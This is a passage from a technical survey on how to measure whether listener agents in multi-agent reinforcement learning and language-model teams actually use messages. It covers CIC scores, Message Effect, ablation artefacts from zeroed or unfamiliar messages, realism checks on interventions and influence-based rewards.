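The researchers also examined the weights through which messages enter the listener's network. If these are all zero, messages can't affect the listener's actions. In the trained agents, they were about as large as the weights on the payoffs, so someone judging by weights alone might have expected messages to matter a great deal. Agents also signalled without benefit in repeated games, where they remembered the previous five rounds. In the two-action version, speaker consistency was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

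The causal influence of communication (CIC) score provided the direct evidence about listening. Over 1,000 test games, the average score was very close to the minimum the researchers reported for a listener unaffected by messages.

| Game size | Messages | Reported minimum CIC | Reported average CIC | Difference | Games less than 2% above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
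| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

The reported minimums can't be mutual information, which is 0 for a listener that ignores messages. They are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages. The calculation appears to have added a constant, ln M, to every score, where M is the number of messages. This would happen, for example, if a program averaged the joint probabilities in step 7 instead of adding them, because p(a) would then be M times too small. That explanation is a conjecture from the arithmetic, but the size of the constant is clear from the reported minimums.

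The constant doesn't change the main finding, since subtracting it leaves average influences of 0.022 nats or less. It does affect how to read the last column of the table. A margin of 2% above the minimum is 0.028 nats in the smallest games and 0.046 in the largest, so the test for "almost no influence" becomes more lenient as the number of messages grows. A researcher who computes CIC correctly would also need to subtract ln M from the published averages before comparing them with the new result.

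### How the score depends on the speaker

CIC weights each message by how often the speaker sends it, so the score can change even if the listener's behavior stays the same. The earlier listener takes action 1 with probability 0.9 after message 1 and 0.2 after message 2, but it gets very different scores with different speakers.

| Share of message 1 | Listener's overall probability of action 1 | Divergence after message 1 | Divergence after message 2 | CIC (nats) |
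|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.550 | 0.293 | 0.258 | 0.275 |
| 99% | 0.893 | 0.0003 | 1.310 | 0.013 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0 | 1.363 | 0 |

When the speaker sends message 1 in 99% of cases, the listener's overall policy is almost the same as its policy after that message, so message 1 has a divergence near zero. Message 2 has a very large divergence but a weight of only 1%. If the speaker always sends message 1 in a given situation, message 2 has no weight and the score is 0. CIC within a situation can't exceed the entropy of the speaker's messages there. In the 99% case, that entropy is 0.056 nats, so CIC can't be higher than that even if the listener obeys every message.

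The middle row would count as "almost no influence" in the two-action matrix games, because 0.013 is below the margin of 0.028. Predictable speakers probably don't explain the low scores in those games. The entropy of the agents' messages there averaged 1.116 nats out of a possible 1.386, so a listener could have scored much more than 0.022. Predictability is harder to rule out as an explanation in the eight-action games, where entropy was 0.855 out of 2.303, but scrambling made no difference to rewards in those games either.

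Sampling makes the problem worse. When a channel has too many messages to test them all, Lowe and colleagues suggest drawing a small set from the speaker's policy. If a speaker sends message 2 only 1% of the time, ten draws will all be message 1 about 90% of the time, and the estimated influence will then be exactly 0.

An experimenter can instead average over what the speaker might have observed. Let s be a possible observation of the speaker and π(m | s) the speaker's policy. The experimenter replaces q(m) with

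q̃(m) = Σ_s p(s | o) π(m | s),

where p(s | o) is the probability that the speaker observes s when the listener observes o. Suppose a scout always sends message 1 when the road is clear and message 2 when it is blocked, half of all roads are blocked, and the driver can't see the road. The ordinary score is 0 in every game because the scout's observation determines its message. With q̃, each message has a probability of 0.5, and the driver from the worked example scores 0.275.

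The averaged score measures how much the driver's action depends on what the scout might have reported if the road had been different, whereas the ordinary score considers only how the scout's message could still have varied after it saw the road. The scout therefore gets credit in the averaged score for passing on a fact about the world. This is usually closer to what people mean when they ask whether a report mattered, but the averaged score still depends on how common each fact is. If only 1% of roads were blocked, the driver's score would fall back to 0.013, although a warning would change its action just as much.

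Averaging doesn't help if the listener can see everything that determines the message. In the payoff-table game, a listener that ignores the table and follows the messages, going left after A and right after B, acts the same as one that ignores the messages and uses the table. Only one message is possible given the table, so both listeners score 0, with or without averaging. If the experimenter averaged over all tables regardless of which one the listener saw, the first listener would score 0.693 and the second would still score 0. But this would require sending B under the left table, a combination neither listener saw in training, so their responses may not reflect anything they learned about messages.

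### Is CIC necessary and sufficient for listening?

In the table summarising their survey of measures, Lowe and colleagues list a positive CIC as both sufficient and necessary for positive listening. It is sufficient, provided that the experimenter holds all other inputs fixed and computes the score from exact probabilities. If CIC is above zero, two messages must produce different action probabilities in the same situation. The action probabilities for at least one of those messages must then differ from those for the zero vector, which is what their definition of positive listening requires. When the probabilities are estimated from sampled actions, a positive score is no longer sufficient, because chance differences between messages also push the estimate above zero.

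A positive CIC is not necessary for a listener to be responsive to communication. CIC is zero when the speaker is deterministic, even if the listener would obey any message it received, as in the payoff-table game. It is also zero for a listener that responds only to whether somebody spoke, unless the list of messages includes silence.

Delayed effects are another exception. Suppose a scout reports a blocked road three timesteps before the junction. The driver continues straight at first, regardless of the report, but remembers it and later turns left. The algorithm measures only the effect on the driver's next action, so it detects no influence when the report arrives. It detects none at the junction either, because the driver's memory, which the algorithm holds fixed, already contains the report, and the scout's latest message is irrelevant. Lowe and colleagues call this version of the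 score a one-step approximation and propose following the listener's behaviour over a longer period in more complex environments. Their own games last a single round, so the approximation misses no later effects there.

The claim of necessity is therefore true only if the listener responds at once, the response appears in its environment action, and the speaker has some chance of sending at least two messages that the listener treats differently. If the speaker is predictable, a low score is weak evidence that the listener ignores its messages. Even so, Lowe and colleagues prefer CIC to switching the channel off after training, since a network may fail when it receives an unfamiliar blank message even if the original messages were useless. They also advise against relying on any single measure.

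### Message Effect

*Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) gives an example of the skewed-speaker problem and a different way to avoid it. In the example, one agent almost always says u and rarely says v, and the other repeats whatever it hears. The mutual information between their messages is tiny, even though the second agent's reply depends entirely on the first agent's message.

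Their alternative, Message Effect, is the KL divergence between the listener's behaviour after the message it actually received and its average behaviour over replacement messages:

ME = D( p(z | m) ‖ p̃(z) ), where p̃(z) = Σ_m′ p̃(m′) p(z | m′).

The experimenter chooses the weights p̃(m′). Bouchacourt and Baroni weight all messages equally, and they hold fixed the listener's input, its previous internal state and the speaker's decision to continue the conversation. The response z includes both the listener's choice and the message it sends back, so the score also covers effects on the reply.

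Equal weights largely remove the dependence on the speaker's habits. For the listener in the worked example, the effect of message 1 is 0.293 nats and that of message 2 is 0.258, however often the speaker sends them. Averaging over the messages actually sent gives these scores:

| Share of message 1 | CIC | Average Message Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 99% | 0.013 | 0.292 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.293 |

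Message Effect, like averaging over observations, changes what is measured. It measures how the listener would respond to a range of messages, including some the speaker may never send. A high score shows that the listener is sensitive to messages, but not that this speaker uses that sensitivity.

Bouchacourt and Baroni applied the measure to a game in which one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. The agents take turns either picking a tool, which ends the game, or sending one of ten symbols, which passes the turn. Both earn a reward if the chosen tool is the better one for that fruit. Some tools are useful for most fruits, so an agent that sees only the tools can do much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers trained agents with and without memory of earlier turns, and with the channel either open or blocked by a fixed dummy symbol. They report results for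 training runs that exceeded 85% success on validation games.

| Memory | Channel | Best tool chosen | Effect of fruit agent on tool agent | Effect of tool agent on fruit agent | Games with influence both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Blocked | 84.8% | 0.133 | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| No | Open | 96.9% | 5.0 | 3.9 | 88% |
| Yes | Blocked | 88.5% | 0.11 | 0.064 | 3.8% |
| Yes | Open | 97.4% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 78% |

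The last column gives the share of two-way games, in which each agent's message had an effect above 0.1 on the other at least once. Opening the channel raised success, the size of the effects and the share of two-way games, so the extra success is unlikely to have come from some side effect of adding a channel. The fruit agent had more influence than the tool agent, which Bouchacourt and Baroni attribute to the tool agent's greater need for information, since it sees the options and makes most of the final choices.

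With the channel blocked, the effects are small but not zero. The agents had received only the dummy symbol, and the researchers measured how they responded when another symbol replaced it. The fruit agent's average effect was 0.133, above the cut-off of 0.1, although no information had passed through the channel. Applying the cut-off in only one direction could therefore mistake a reaction to an unfamiliar symbol for communication. Requiring influence in both directions kept such mistakes below 4% of games.

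Three of the four open-channel averages in the table are higher than the measure's definition allows. With ten equally weighted messages, the average p̃(z) includes the response to the actual message with a weight of one tenth. It therefore can't be less than a tenth of p(z | m), and the divergence can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A likely reason for the higher values is that the researchers estimated p̃ by drawing ten replacement symbols at random. Ten draws miss the actual symbol about 35% of the time, and the ratio of probabilities then has no upper limit. The opening dummy message, which they also replaced, may contribute. The contrast between 0.133 and 5.0 is too large for this problem to overturn the result, but the open-channel values shouldn't be taken as exact amounts of information.

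Memory improved success slightly but reduced the measured effects. Agents with memory had found another way to signal. For example, a tool agent would continue the game if its first tool had a round end, and the fruit agent could learn about the tools from the game continuing. Message Effect can't detect this because it holds the decision to continue fixed and changes only the symbol. The lower scores for agents with memory therefore reflect a shift between channels, not necessarily less influence between the agents.

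Measuring influence also doesn't reveal what the messages are about. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained classifiers to identify the objects in a game from the conversation. The classifiers named the fruit correctly in 37% of cases, compared with 5.8% for guesses based on how common each fruit was. However, each agent had developed its own code, so someone who had learned to read one agent's messages could not have used that knowledge to read its partner's. When the researchers paired an agent with a copy of itself, success fell to 67%, lower than agents achieved with no communication at all.

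### A listener that learns to do without its guide

In *Mastering emergent language*, Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019) used CIC to follow one listener through training. Their agents move around a grid of rooms and carry out instructions such as putting one object next to another. The researchers first trained a guide to do the task and to express what it had worked out in one of nine possible messages, each made of two tokens from a vocabulary of three. They then paired the guide with a new learner that received a message at every timestep. The learner mastered all six levels faster with a guide than without one.

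Mul and colleagues computed CIC on 500 validation episodes throughout the learner's training. On five levels it tended to fall as the learner improved. On the sixth and simplest level it rose at first, but it also trended downward once they included later training. They conclude that messages strongly affect a beginner and matter less as the learner becomes more confident in its own policy. This is plausible, since the learner sees the same surroundings and receives the same instructions as the guide, and can in principle solve every level alone. An agent can therefore stop using a channel that was essential to its training, so a high score early in training is weak evidence about the finished system.

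The fall in CIC has another possible explanation. The guide kept learning alongside the learner, so its messages could change too. If the guide's messages became more predictable in each situation, CIC would fall even if the learner responded to every message as before. Computing the score with the same fixed message weights at every stage would separate the two explanations. The learner's actions did become less closely tied to particular messages as training went on, which gives some support to the study's explanation.

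Mul and colleagues also tested the learner by sending it messages. They chose the point in training when CIC was highest and worked out which action usually followed each message. By sending the right sequence, they made the learner turn on the spot and walk in a circle. They then sent 500 random messages with strongly associated actions, and the learner took the expected action 76% of the time on one level and 72% on another. This test doesn't depend on how often the guide would have sent each message. The percentages include cases in which the learner would have taken the expected action anyway, so they overstate how often a message changed its action. The learner sometimes acted against the message, probably because a random instruction often conflicted with what it could see.

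### Following orders and judging messages

Going against a message can be a sign of careful listening. In *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, Peters (2025) objects that CIC measures only a direct correlation between messages and actions, and so highlights order-following. Peters, the first author of the survey that defined positive listening by how effectively a receiver uses information, argues that the score overlooks an agent's ability to assess, reject or reinterpret a message in light of its context.

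CIC measures a causal effect rather than a correlation, because the experimenter sets the message and holds the listener's situation fixed. A listener can also score highly without simply obeying messages. In the match-and-mismatch game, the listener gets the maximum score for reinterpreting each message correctly.

CIC can give the same score to an agent that reads a message and rejects it as to one that never reads messages. If a driver hears "clear", compares the report with the floodwater it can see, and turns left anyway, and it also turns left after "blocked", its CIC in that situation is 0. Averaging over situations hides further differences. A driver that always follows an evenly balanced stream of messages in one situation out of four, and ignores them in the rest, has an average CIC of 0.173 nats. A driver that goes the way the message indicates with a probability of about 0.79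 in every situation has the same average, although only the first driver adapts its trust to the circumstances.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Lowe and colleagues never meant positive listening to include good judgement. Peters plans to develop a new measure of good judgement, but the interventions that produce CIC already provide much of the missing information. An experimenter can report the score for each situation as well as the average, and compare situations in which the driver's own observation supports the message, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. A driver that obeys when it can't see the road but stops obeying when it sees water is weighing the report against its own evidence. A driver that never reads its messages would score zero in all three kinds of situation.

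## When replaced messages fall outside the listener's training distribution

A listener that received a message in every training episode has never had to act on a vector of zeros. Its performance may therefore drop sharply when a test switches off the channel after training, even if the messages carried no useful information. Lowe and colleagues distrust such tests for this reason.

Suppose a speaker can send four messages, and each reaches the listener as a vector with a one in that message's position and zeros elsewhere. The listener starts with a score of −1 for going left, adds 2 for whichever message arrives, and goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

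| What the listener receives | Score for left | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four trained messages | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.73 |
| Zero vector | −1 | 0.27 |

Swapping one trained message for another doesn't change the listener's action probabilities, so CIC is 0 for any speaker. Replacing a message with zeros moves 0.46 of the probability from the left action to the right action and changes which action is most likely. An auditor who relied on this ablation would report a large effect for a listener that responds identically to every message it was trained on.

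Training doesn't prevent this, because a listener that started from a score of 1 and added nothing for any message would act identically in every training episode and earn the same reward. Ordinary gradient descent also tends to leave part of the score in the message weights, because each step changes the starting score and the weight of the received message by equal amounts. If these values begin at zero and the four messages are equally common, the starting score ends up about four times as large as each message weight. For a total of 1, the values would be 0.8 and 0.2, and a zero vector would lower the probability of left from 0.73 to 0.69. The larger error in the table would require other initial values or a more complicated network.

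The example listener also meets Lowe and colleagues' definition of positive listening, which compares the listener's policy after a message with its policy after a zero vector. Their definition therefore has the same weakness that they criticise in ablation tests. Cope and Schoots include silence among the messages that agents can send, but this helps only if speakers send it often enough in training for the listener to learn a response. It is safer to compare only real messages with one another, and by that test the example listener shows no listening.

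### Zeroed caches between language models

When the message is a key-value cache, filling it with zeros still affects the receiver. A language model reads its cache through attention, which gives each stored position a weight proportional to e^score, where the score measures how well that position matches the current query. A zeroed position always scores 0, and since e^0 = 1, it still takes a share of the attention while contributing nothing to the output. Suppose a receiver's prompt has 50 positions that each score 1, and the experimenter adds a zeroed cache of 100 positions. The zeros take 100/(100 + 50 × 2.72), or 42%, of the attention, which weakens everything the receiver reads from its own prompt.

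*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* shows how much zeroed messages can hurt the receiver's performance. In one test, the sender saw four invented names, each paired with an invented word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. The receiver could not see the pairs, so it would score 25% by guessing. The study compared the sender's real cache with a zeroed cache of the same size and with a cache from a sender that had read four irrelevant pairs. Each percentage below covers three runs of 500 questions.

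| Receiver | Real cache | Irrelevant pairs | Zeroed cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 24.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9% | 22.7% | 9.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.1% | 24.1% | 0% |

Receivers given irrelevant pairs did about as well as guessing. Receivers given zeros did much worse, although a receiver that knows nothing should still pick the right name about a quarter of the time. Most of their outputs therefore can't have been valid choices among the four names, and the study counted unreadable answers as wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the real cache raised accuracy by 98 percentage points compared with zeros but by 76 compared with irrelevant pairs. The extra 22 points come from using zeros as the replacement and have nothing to do with the facts in the message.

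The same study tested Qwen3-8B on medical exam questions that the receiver could try to answer alone. Zeroing the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, while substituting a cache from another question lowered it by 0.4, which was indistinguishable from no loss. The study attributes most of the 14.7-point drop to losing the benefit of receiving any well-formed computation from a sender. Damage from the zeros could also explain the drop, and probably explains at least part of it, given how badly zeros affected the same model in the test with invented names. Running the receiver with no cache would help separate the two explanations, since an absent cache takes up no attention.

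### Unfamiliar messages and unfamiliar pairings

Zero vectors and random noise are usually messages that the listener never received in training. A real message from another episode is familiar, but the listener may never have received it together with the current observation, even though each appeared separately in training.

Either kind of unfamiliar input can create a false effect or hide a real one. In a version of the payoff-table game, the speaker sends A or B under the left payoff table and C or D under the right one. The table below gives the probability that each of four invented listeners goes left under the left payoff table. In every case the speaker sent A, and the auditor replaced it with either a zero vector or C.

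| Test | After A | After B | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar message, false effect | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 (zeros) |
| Unfamiliar message, hidden effect | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 (zeros) |
| Unfamiliar pairing, false effect | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.27 (C) |
| Unfamiliar pairing, hidden effect | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 (C) |

The top row shows the listener from the worked example. The next listener starts with a score of 2, adds nothing for A and subtracts 4 for B. Because A adds nothing, replacing it with zeros has no effect, although replacing it with B would reverse the listener's choice. But if A and B lead to different policies, the policy after zeros must differ from at least one of them, so the auditor would find an effect by also testing episodes in which the speaker sent B.

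In the third row, the listener goes left under the left table whichever message it normally receives there. Its network contains a unit that responds only to C combined with the left table, a combination that never occurred in training, so no reward or penalty adjusted the unit's effect on the action. When the auditor sends C, the unit subtracts 4 from a score of 3 and the listener turns right. In the bottom row, the listener's action depends heavily on whether it receives A or B, but its untrained response to C under the left table happens to match its response to A.

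Whether an effect counts as false depends on what the auditor wants to know. The third listener would turn right if it received C under the left table, but this result can mislead an auditor who is studying how messages affect the listener in normal operation. An auditor who worries that an attacker might take over the speaker would want to know about that response, because the test can find weaknesses that ordinary messages don't trigger.

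### How deletion changes what later agents read

*The Trace Is the State* proves a lower limit on how far deleting a message changes the inputs of later agents. It considers teams of language-model agents whose prompts include earlier messages word for word. Let π(∅) be the probability that the speaker would have sent a blank message anyway. Let P be the distribution of what a later agent reads when the speaker writes normally, and P_∅ its distribution when the experimenter always substitutes the blank. Provided that the speaker doesn't always send the blank,

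TV(P, P_∅) ≥ 1 − π(∅),

where TV is the total variation distance.

The proof uses the event that the later agent's prompt contains a message from the speaker other than the blank. This event has probability 1 − π(∅) in normal operation and 0 after deletion. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is at least 1 − π(∅). If a speaker leaves its message blank one time in twenty, deletion shifts the distribution of the later agent's input by at least 0.95 in total variation distance. When agents pass on messages in altered form, the lower bound includes only messages that always lead to the later agent reading something it could never have read after a blank.

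The effect on the team's results depends on how much the later agent's input matters. Let V(x) be the team's expected reward when the later agent reads x. The paper defines the ablation bias as

B = E_P[V] − E_P∅[V],

and shows that its size can't exceed the range of V multiplied by the total variation distance. If the expected reward is between 0.5 and 0.7 whatever the agent reads, the bias is at most 0.2. More runs give more precise estimates of the two averages but don't bring them closer together, because the difference between them is a property of the two distributions. The shift can also be as large as possible while the bias is zero, as happens when the team does equally well with and without the message.

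B is a bias only if the goal is to value a message relative to others the speaker might have written, as *The Trace Is the State* aims to do. Deletion measures the message's value relative to writing nothing. This adds the same offset to the value of every candidate message at a given point, so their ranking stays correct. Comparisons between points in a conversation, or between agents, can be wrong because the offsets differ.

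The proposition also doesn't depend on the listener's training. Its proof works for any fixed replacement, so if a scout sends "clear" half the time, replacing all its messages with "clear" shifts the driver's input by at least 0.5. Even if a listener received thousands of blanks in training, replacing every message with a blank shifts its input by at least 0.95 when the speaker now sends blanks only one time in twenty. The limit measures how far an intervention departs from normal operation, and a large departure doesn't by itself make the listener's response an artefact.

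The researchers measured the bias on 150 mathematics problems. One agent planned a solution, another worked it out and a third checked it. The researchers removed the planner's message. Bias seemed most likely on 52 of the problems, where different plans led to different success rates and the final answer depended relatively strongly on the plan. Removing the plan lowered the success rate on these problems by only 0.02 on average, but the estimated change on each problem averaged 0.20 in absolute value. Some of that 0.20 is probably chance, since the measured success rates of two sets of 16 runs differ by about 0.14 on average when the true success rate is 50% for both.

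Bias was exactly zero in 22 of the 23 problems where the answer depended on the plan but different plans led to equal success. Almost all of these were problems that every run solved or every run failed. Replacing the plan with a placeholder instead of an empty message made no detectable difference. These teams handled a missing message much better than the cache receivers handled zeros, perhaps because a prompt with an empty field is still fairly ordinary text.

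### Replacements that the speaker might have sent

Resampling the message from the speaker's policy, given what the speaker actually observed, ensures that the listener receives inputs with the same distribution as in normal operation, so the shift in the proposition is zero. If the speaker's policy hasn't changed since the listener was trained, the listener has probably encountered both the messages and their pairings with its own observation.

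Like CIC, though, resampling gives a deterministic speaker a score of zero and easily misses the effects of messages the speaker rarely sends. It also takes a lot of compute with language models, because the speaker must write a complete new message for each draw.

Other-episode messages offer a wider range of replacements. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* shuffles the caches within a batch of questions so that every receiver gets a cache from a different question. The batch contains the same caches before and after the shuffle, so the replacements are as well formed as the originals. The paper concludes that distribution shift can't cause a difference in accuracy between the original and shuffled conditions. This is true of the caches alone, but the shuffle can still pair caches and questions in ways that never occur in normal operation. For example, in the test with invented names,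 a receiver with a shuffled cache had to find a word that the cache's sender had never seen.

A geometric result from interpretability research shows how combining familiar parts can produce something unfamiliar. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) consider interventions that copy part of one internal state of a network into another. Suppose a network's normal states fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce an abnormal state unless the normal states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In such a box, any normal value of one coordinate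 can occur with any normal value of the other.

The corresponding condition for messages is that every message can accompany every observation. It holds if the scout's view of the road is independent of everything the driver sees. It fails in the payoff-table game, where the table determines which messages the speaker can send. An experimenter can reduce the problem by taking replacements only from episodes where the listener saw the same or a very similar thing. This requires a lot of data, and if no two episodes look alike to the listener, there may be no suitable replacements.

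### Training listeners to expect missing messages

If an experimenter controls training, they can make blanks familiar by deleting some messages while the agents learn. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) tested this in a referential game. The speaker described a photograph using ten symbols from an alphabet of 20, and the listener tried to pick it out from up to 4,096 candidates. In some training runs, the channel replaced each symbol with an "unknown" marker with probability 0.5. The results below are for listeners choosing among 1,024 photographs.

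| Training | Accuracy with full messages | Accuracy with each symbol masked half the time |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Each symbol masked half the time | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Masking could have caused the fall from 0.99 to 0.11 by removing information, by presenting the listener with a marker it had never seen, or both. Comparing pairs trained with and without masking can't separate these causes, because Vital and colleagues found that speakers trained with masking also learned to include redundant information. With 4,096 candidates, pairs trained with masking did about as well with five symbols missing as pairs trained without it did with one missing. Training the listener with masks while keeping the speaker fixed would better estimate how much the marker itself disrupts a listener that hasn't trained with it.

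Redundancy also makes auditing harder. If every fact appears in several symbols, removing any one of them has little effect even though the listener relies on the message, just as removing one of two identical warnings doesn't change what a driver does. Training with masking can also impair learning. With only 16 candidates in training, pairs trained with masking scored 0.55 on full messages, compared with 0.67 for pairs trained without it. The difference disappeared with 1,024 candidates.

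Training also has to include the particular blank that the auditor plans to use, because a listener used to masked symbols may not cope with a vector of zeros. If the channel masks each of ten symbols half the time, it hides the whole message in only about one game in 1,024. Familiarity with one kind of noise may not help with another. When Vital and colleagues added random noise to the photographs, training with masked messages gave no advantage as long as the messages were complete.

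Cope and Schoots use message mutation in training, which addresses unfamiliar pairings of symbols and observations. With a fixed probability, the channel replaces the speaker's symbol with one drawn at random from the alphabet, so any symbol can arrive alongside any observation. A gentler variant excludes symbols already sent in the episode, so it leaves out some pairings. They introduced mutation to help agents communicate with partners they had never met, but it would also prepare a listener for swapped messages.

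Mutation makes messages less reliable, so a good listener should rely on them less. Suppose there are two equally common messages, and 20% of the time the channel replaces the one sent with a random draw from the two. Half of the replacements match the original, so 10% of messages are wrong. A driver whose own view is right 95% of the time should then trust that view over a conflicting message, whereas a driver trained with a perfect channel should always follow an honest and accurate scout. Training with mutation can therefore change how much the listener relies on messages, which is what the test is supposed to measure. It also can't help an auditor who receives an already trained system.

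### Retraining without the channel

Another option is to train new agents with no channel and compare their success with that of the original agents. The new listener never learns to rely on messages, so their absence can't disrupt it. This is a good test of whether a channel helps a team learn the task. Lowe and colleagues regard higher reward after adding a channel as sufficient evidence of communication. They caution that a lack of improvement doesn't rule out communication, because agents without a channel may learn to coordinate through a convention.

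But retraining produces a different listener. A driver trained without messages has to learn to recognise floodwater, which a driver that always hears from a scout may never do. Both may reach their destination equally often, even if the original driver obeys every message. Equal success therefore shows that the task doesn't require the channel, but not how much the original driver uses it. Retraining is also expensive. Each condition needs several training runs because results vary by chance between runs, and few auditors could afford even one run for a large language model.

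Researchers who explain image classifiers face a similar choice. They can test whether a classifier relies on certain pixels by blacking them out, but this produces images unlike those in its training data. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, mention this as a related problem for explanation methods that alter inputs. In remove-and-retrain, the researcher trains a new classifier on the altered images, so its training data includes black patches. However, the result shows only whether the missing pixels contained information that a classifier could use, and the original classifier may have relied on something else.

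### Checking whether a replacement is realistic

If an auditor has to use a replacement message that is unfamiliar to the listener, they can check how unusual it is and how the listener reacts. Zhang and Emu run both checks alongside their interventions. They borrow much of their method from activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a network's internal state with values from another run and observe the effect on its output. They cite a 2024 paper in which Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda favor replacements from the network's normal distribution over random noise.

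*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested whether altered internal states of the language model Gemma 3 were realistic by comparing the size of the changes with natural variation across 3,000 trials. The altered states were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long as the originals, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. The cosine similarity between altered and original states, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was above 0.99. However, the middle 90% of natural pairs had similarities between 0.997 and 1.000, so a similarity just above 0.99 would still be unusual.

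The study's better evidence comes from comparing positions in the text. The interventions moved the internal states away from normal by similar amounts at every position but affected the model's behaviour at only one, a pattern that general disruption would be unlikely to produce. An auditor of messages could make a similar comparison by changing a part of the message that should matter and a part that shouldn't by equal amounts.

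A change's distance from normal inputs doesn't determine whether it is harmful, because some large changes are harmless and some small ones aren't. Grant and colleagues call a change harmless if the later layers of the network respond as they would have without it. In the extreme case, a listener whose message weights are all zero is unaffected even by wild noise. They call a change pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that normal inputs leave inactive, like the unit that responded to C under the left table. They add that the same change can be harmless to one claim about a network and harmful to another.

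Liu and Chen tested whether distance could detect hidden pathways. They added artificial units to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, designing the units to stay inactive on every test sentence. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions intended to change the model's choice of pronoun or verb form, and switched the added units off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them.

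The researchers scored each detection method by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen intervention that worked through the hidden units as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Two common measures of distance from normal internal states scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on pronouns, and at most 0.62 on any task. On pronouns, the interventions that worked through hidden units tended to be closer to normal states than the genuine ones. Passing such a realism check is therefore weak evidence that an intervention worked through the network's usual mechanism.

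Liu and Chen got better results with a method that used units deeper in the network. They recorded the normal range of each later unit, repeated the intervention with every unit confined to its range, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their ranges. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. An auditor who can inspect a listener's internal units could apply the same test to a replaced message, but unusual combinations of normal values would still be hard to detect.

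These artificial pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test that deliberately excluded the part of the internal state known to carry the relevant information.

An auditor can also check a replacement message without access to the listener's internal units, by sending it when the listener already has all the information it needs and observing the listener's outputs. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, random caches with realistic means and variances caused accuracy to collapse on questions that the receiver could have answered alone. Missing information can't explain that, so the caches must have disrupted the receiver. In the study, the collapse serves only as confirmation that the intervention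 reached the receiver.

The listener's wrong answers are also informative, because a disrupted listener should produce invalid or scattered answers, while one that follows a false message should give the answer the message implies. In the same study's test with invented names, about 64% of receivers' answers matched the answer to another question when they were given that question's cache, compared with 21% to 23% when the cache contained irrelevant pairs. In one of the experiments by Gazzaev and colleagues, accuracy was 9.8% with no message and 0.0% with a message that pointed to a different answer, whereas a confused listener would probably have guessed a few answers correctly.

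An auditor should choose the replacements before seeing their effects. Liu and Chen optimised an intervention to change a model's pronoun. When detectable hidden pathways were present, between 81% and 100% of the intervention's successes relied mainly on them. Searching for the message that most changes a listener's action could similarly lead to untrained responses. This search is useful for finding messages that an attacker might exploit, but its results will tend to exaggerate how much the listener depends on the messages it normally receives.

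## Rewarding speakers for influencing listeners

Jaques and colleagues used message interventions during training to measure how much a speaker's messages influenced listeners, and added that measure to the speaker's reward. They hoped this would help agents learn to coordinate, which self-interested agents often fail to do even when they have a communication channel. Whether rewarding influence helps the listeners depends on how closely a message's influence correlates with its usefulness to them.

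### How the reward works

At each timestep, a speaker receives

r = αe + βc,

where e is the environment's reward, c is the speaker's influence, and α and β set their weights. The influence is

c = Σ_j D( p(a_j | o_j, m) ‖ Σ_m′ q(m′) p(a_j | o_j, m′) ),

where m is the message the speaker sent, q(m′) is the probability of each message it might have sent, and the outer sum covers every listener j. As before, o_j includes the listener's memory. The KL divergence compares the listener's policy after the actual message with its policy averaged over the possible messages. On average, c equals the mutual information that CIC measures. Jaques and colleagues reward the value for the particular message, not the average, because they expect a speaker to learn more easily from a signal that singles out its influential messages.

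Suppose a scout has two equally likely messages, and a driver turns left with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. Either message has 0.37 nats of influence on the driver. In one of Jaques and colleagues' games, the best weights were α = 1 and β = 4.825. With those weights, either message would add 1.8 to the scout's reward, and collecting an apple would add 1.

Each agent has one network with two output layers, called heads. One head chooses actions and learns only from e. The other chooses a symbol to send to all the other agents and learns from αe + βc, so the influence reward trains only the choice of messages.

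To compute c, the training program has to run each listener's policy on messages the speaker didn't send, so it needs access to every agent's network. Jaques and colleagues remove this requirement by giving each agent a model of the other agents, a second set of network layers that learns to predict the others' next actions from their previous actions and the agent's own view. The agent runs this model on actions it could have taken and rewards itself according to how much the predictions change.

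An inaccurate model gives an inaccurate reward, so an agent receives the reward only when it can see the agent it is trying to influence. Jaques and colleagues note that this restriction could also encourage agents to stay close together. The model is also trained on few examples of rare actions, so an agent could earn reward for an effect that exists only in the model's predictions. The researchers tested the model on influence through actions, not through messages.

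### The experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

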